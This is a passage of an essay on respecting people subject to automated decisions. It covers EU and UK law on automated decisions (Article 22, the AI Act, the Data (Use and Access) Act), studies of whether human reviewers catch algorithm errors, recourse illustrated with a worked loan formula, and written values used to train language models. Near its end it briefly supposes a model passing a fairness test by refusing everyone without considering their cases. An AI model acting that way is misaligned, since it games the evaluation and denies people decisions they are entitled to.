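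In a 2024 essay, Amodei sketched one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Deciding what to reward is close to setting the priorities that Moor wanted to keep for humans. Democratic oversight could keep those priorities in human hands only if the people in charge understood what they were approving. The elected cabinet that approved Robodebt relied on a proposal that did not mention averaging.

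## Rules, design and training meant to make systems respect people

People who received Robodebt's letters had no proper explanation of how the scheme calculated their debts. Some laws now give people a right to such an explanation when a decision is made about them, and to access to a person who can change the result. Designers have looked for ways to make refusals easier to reverse, and AI companies train their models on written statements about how to treat people.

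### A right to reach a person

The best-known of these laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the result.

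The article is meant to give people someone who will answer their reasons, which Strawson's objective attitude leaves out. It protects a loan applicant better than a benefit claimant, because if a national law authorises an agency's automated decisions, that law also sets the safeguards, and they may be weaker.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole in the article. A credit agency can say that it only produces a score and that the bank decides, even if the bank hardly looks at anything else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a bank turned down a loan applicant. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a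 refusal almost every time.

The SCHUFA ruling made the company that understands a credit score answerable for it, but did not ban such scores, since the exceptions to Article 22 still apply. Adding a member of staff to the process does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that staff involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber locked drivers out of its app for suspected fraud.

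A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

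Giving an explanation like this treats the customer as someone who can understand and dispute a reason. It can also reveal a simple mistake, such as counting a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

Both rulings still stand in December 2026, but the EU may change the law they interpret. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut businesses' costs. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments were also unhappy with the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March a draft from the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains a compromise that would keep the prohibition but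 loosen the exception for contracts. For example, a lender could then automate a decision even if a person could also have made it.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position in October 2026 and that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. For now, Article 22 applies as before.

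*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's text would let organisations refuse, or charge for, personal data requests they judge abusive. This less prominent part of the package could matter just as much, because people often need to see their data before they can show that a decision was wrong. Uber drivers, for example, have used data requests to defend their rights at work.

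### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before anyone uses them. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Developers of such systems must build them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

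A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when the machine did not decide alone, so it could help the many people whose cases an official signs off.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. Rijo reports that a regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the change as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

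### Britain and the United Nations

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes how the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to fit one of the three exceptions. An organisation may now generally let a machine decide alone if people can give their side, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

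This turns a protection people had by default into one they have to ask for. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections", Computer Weekly reports. That seems too strong, since people still have the right to contest a decision. But having to ask does the most harm to those least able to use that right, such as people who are ill or do not read English well.

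Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which heard Carlo's evidence, agreed with much of the criticism. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it concludes that British law does not adequately protect people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. People often do not know that AI has affected them, and developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, whose warning about moral crumple zones Susienka quotes.

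The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a single regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

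The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by the deadline. Claimants therefore cannot rely on the recommendations yet.

The UN Human Rights Council has used stronger language about respect, but it has no more power to enforce it. On 6 October 2026 it adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. The preamble calls for human dignity and agency to "remain central" to the design and use of AI, and for meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. Campaigners can quote the resolution to ministers, but the council's resolutions do not bind states, so a woman whose benefit has stopped cannot use it to get her money back. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the law professor Yuval Shany describes it as the council's first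 detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. He welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to correct the machine. The bail studies measured whether judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations overall. Other researchers have studied what people do when a recommendation is wrong.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

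| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced specialists were right less than half the time. They were looking at the same images the AI had supposedly assessed, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

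Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they did not know about the fault and overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and other records, which may be why they noticed that a score did not fit.

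In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on how people use advice in public decisions. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

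Human review can therefore work, but a law that merely requires a reviewer does little to ensure that it does. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system, which seems better than only requiring a person to sign off on decisions.

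Organisations may not realise that they lack a real reviewer. The legal publisher Chambers reports that Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator found that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it.

The Home Office's tool for sorting immigration cases, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), shows how the design of a screen can affect a review. It recommends what officials should do next about a person's case. In 2024 The Guardian reported, from training manuals that campaigners had obtained, that officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button but had to give a written explanation to reject it. The Home Office said that the tool followed fixed rules and that a person remained responsible for every decision.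 Even so, an official with a hundred cases to clear has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that incentive, but it would slow everyone down.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether IPIC's reviewers catch its errors. In *Automated Discrimination*, a study for the campaign group Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) calls the tool opaque and reports that officials routinely cite national security when refusing to release information about the government's immigration and border systems.

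The share of recommendations that officials accept does not show whether they catch the errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would accept 950. A reviewer who accepts 980 has let at least 30 errors through, but nobody can tell this from the acceptance rate without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing in invented files with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. It could also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has formed her own view, though this would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

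### A loan applicant three points short

Even a careful reviewer may confirm a refusal. The person then needs recourse, a practical way to change or overturn the decision. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 10:

score = 2 × years in current job + savings in thousands of pounds − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with three years in her job, £4,000 in savings and one missed payment scores 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 and needs three more points.

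| What changes | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She saves another £3,000 | 6 + 7 − 3 = 10 | Loan |
| She stays in her job for another year | 8 + 4 − 3 = 9 | Refusal |
| She stays another year and saves £1,000 | 8 + 5 − 3 = 10 | Loan |
| The bank finds that it recorded the missed payment by mistake | 6 + 4 − 0 = 10 | Loan |
| She moves to a better-paid job and saves £3,000 | 0 + 7 − 3 = 4 | Refusal |

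The last row shows why advice about a single item can mislead. If a bank tells her only to save more, she might change jobs to do so and lose six points. Good advice has to consider how she would make the change and what else would change with it.

The easiest route to the loan also depends on the person. An applicant who saves £200 a month and stays in her job gains points in both ways and reaches 10 after nine months. One who can save only £50 a month needs fourteen months. The same formula therefore makes the poorer applicant wait five months longer for the same loan.

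In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a refusal by naming a small change that would have reversed it, much as the Court of Justice later suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a method for checking whether a formula leaves people any way to change the outcome. For each applicant, their program looks for the easiest change she could actually make that would bring her up to the pass mark. If there is none, the bank knows that its system gives her no way to pass.

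That would happen if the bank scored people on age alone. With a pass mark of 35, an applicant aged 30 could pass only by waiting five years. Suppose instead that the bank kept the rest of the formula but replaced the points for years in a job with 0.2 points for each year of age. At 30 she would still score 7, and she could still save £3,000. But her steady work would earn her no points, and she would have to wait fifteen years to gain three from her age. If the formula favoured the young, waiting would lower her score. This denies her autonomy in Nussbaum's sense, since part of the decision does not depend on how she has run her life.

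Recourse gives people a way to plan around a decision, which is a form of respect. It works only if the bank keeps its formula stable. Otherwise the applicant might save for nine months and then find that the pass mark has risen to 12. Recourse also makes it easier to game the formula. For example, she could borrow £3,000 from her sister for a day, which would raise her score without making her any more likely to repay.

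Advice on what to change is also the wrong kind of help for many decisions. It doesn't help a disabled claimant to learn that she would qualify if she were more disabled. The woman who moved twice to escape a violent partner cannot undo the moves, and an agency should not want her to. She needs someone to accept the refuge's letter and change the decision. Even the loan applicant may have an argument that a list of changes gives her no way to make, for instance that she missed the payment because her employer paid her late.

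### Written values for language models

A language model can at least process an argument like hers, and its developer has some influence over how it responds. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. The document mostly explains the values it sets out, on the theory that a model will then apply them better in unfamiliar cases. Claude models use the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic uses the results in training.

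Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but Claude's constitution sets some limits to protect users. Claude should refuse instructions to demean users, tell them what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, and take no part in illegal discrimination against them. These rules are meant to give users some of the consideration a good official would show them, even when the business would prefer less.

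However, the decision subject is often not the user. When a caseworker asks a model to assess a claim, the caseworker is the user and the claimant is only described in the file. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about the people its actions affect, but this leaves much more to the model's judgement than the specific promises to users do.

Several tests have examined whether models follow such documents, though few concern respect directly. *SpecEval* (2025) used other models as judges to check 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Another 2025 study, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. The models' responses differed significantly on over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models also broke the company's published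 guidelines far more often on the requests where models disagreed most. Developers have since replaced many of these models, but any code of conduct can leave unsettled which of two good values should take priority when they conflict.

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make 70 kinds of decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, sex and race. Without further instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying, for example, that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced these differences. Written instructions can therefore change a model's decisions as well as its tone. But equal treatment is only one part of respect, and a model could pass this test by refusing everyone without considering their cases.

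The wording of the instructions also matters, as the wording of the messages against cheating did in the die-roll game. A general commitment to dignity may help a claimant less than a plain instruction not to recommend refusal until she has had a chance to reply.

### Courtesy without power

Critics can object that this training mainly improves the tone. A model can thank a claimant for her patience, acknowledge that her situation must be stressful and then refuse her claim, while nobody who could change the decision learns what she wrote. On this view, politeness gives the appearance of respect and may do harm by making people less likely to complain.

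Some evidence supports this worry. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students had to meet a target for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke after the decision thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People seem to value a hearing for its own sake, so an organisation can make them feel better treated without giving them any influence, and a chatbot lets it offer such hearings at very little cost.

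Courtesy has value, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. An insulting refusal is worse than a civil one, even when neither leaves room for an appeal. If respect is a way of treating people, manners are part of it. A clear and patient explanation can also help someone see that she has grounds to challenge the decision.

Courtesy cannot replace the power to contest a decision. Suppose one agency sends a claimant a warm letter that regrets any inconvenience but gives her no way to reply. Another sends two blunt lines with the reason, the phone number of an official who can reverse the decision, and a promise to keep paying her until she has been heard. The second letter treats her with more respect, because what she says can still change the decision. A language model could write either letter, but the agency decides whether she can reach someone with the power to reverse the decision.

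Some people are never told that a system has scored them, so a right of appeal is no use to them. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, warns in *The harms are here* (2026) that scores which people "never see or understand" will increasingly shape their access to public services.

Others get a letter and never reply. Of the 495 eligible people whom the benefits agency wrongly flagged, suppose 40% reply to its letter and the agency corrects all their cases. Then 198 people get their money back and 297 do not. If the agency treated those 198 corrections as evidence that its rule was faulty, it would look for the other 297 itself.
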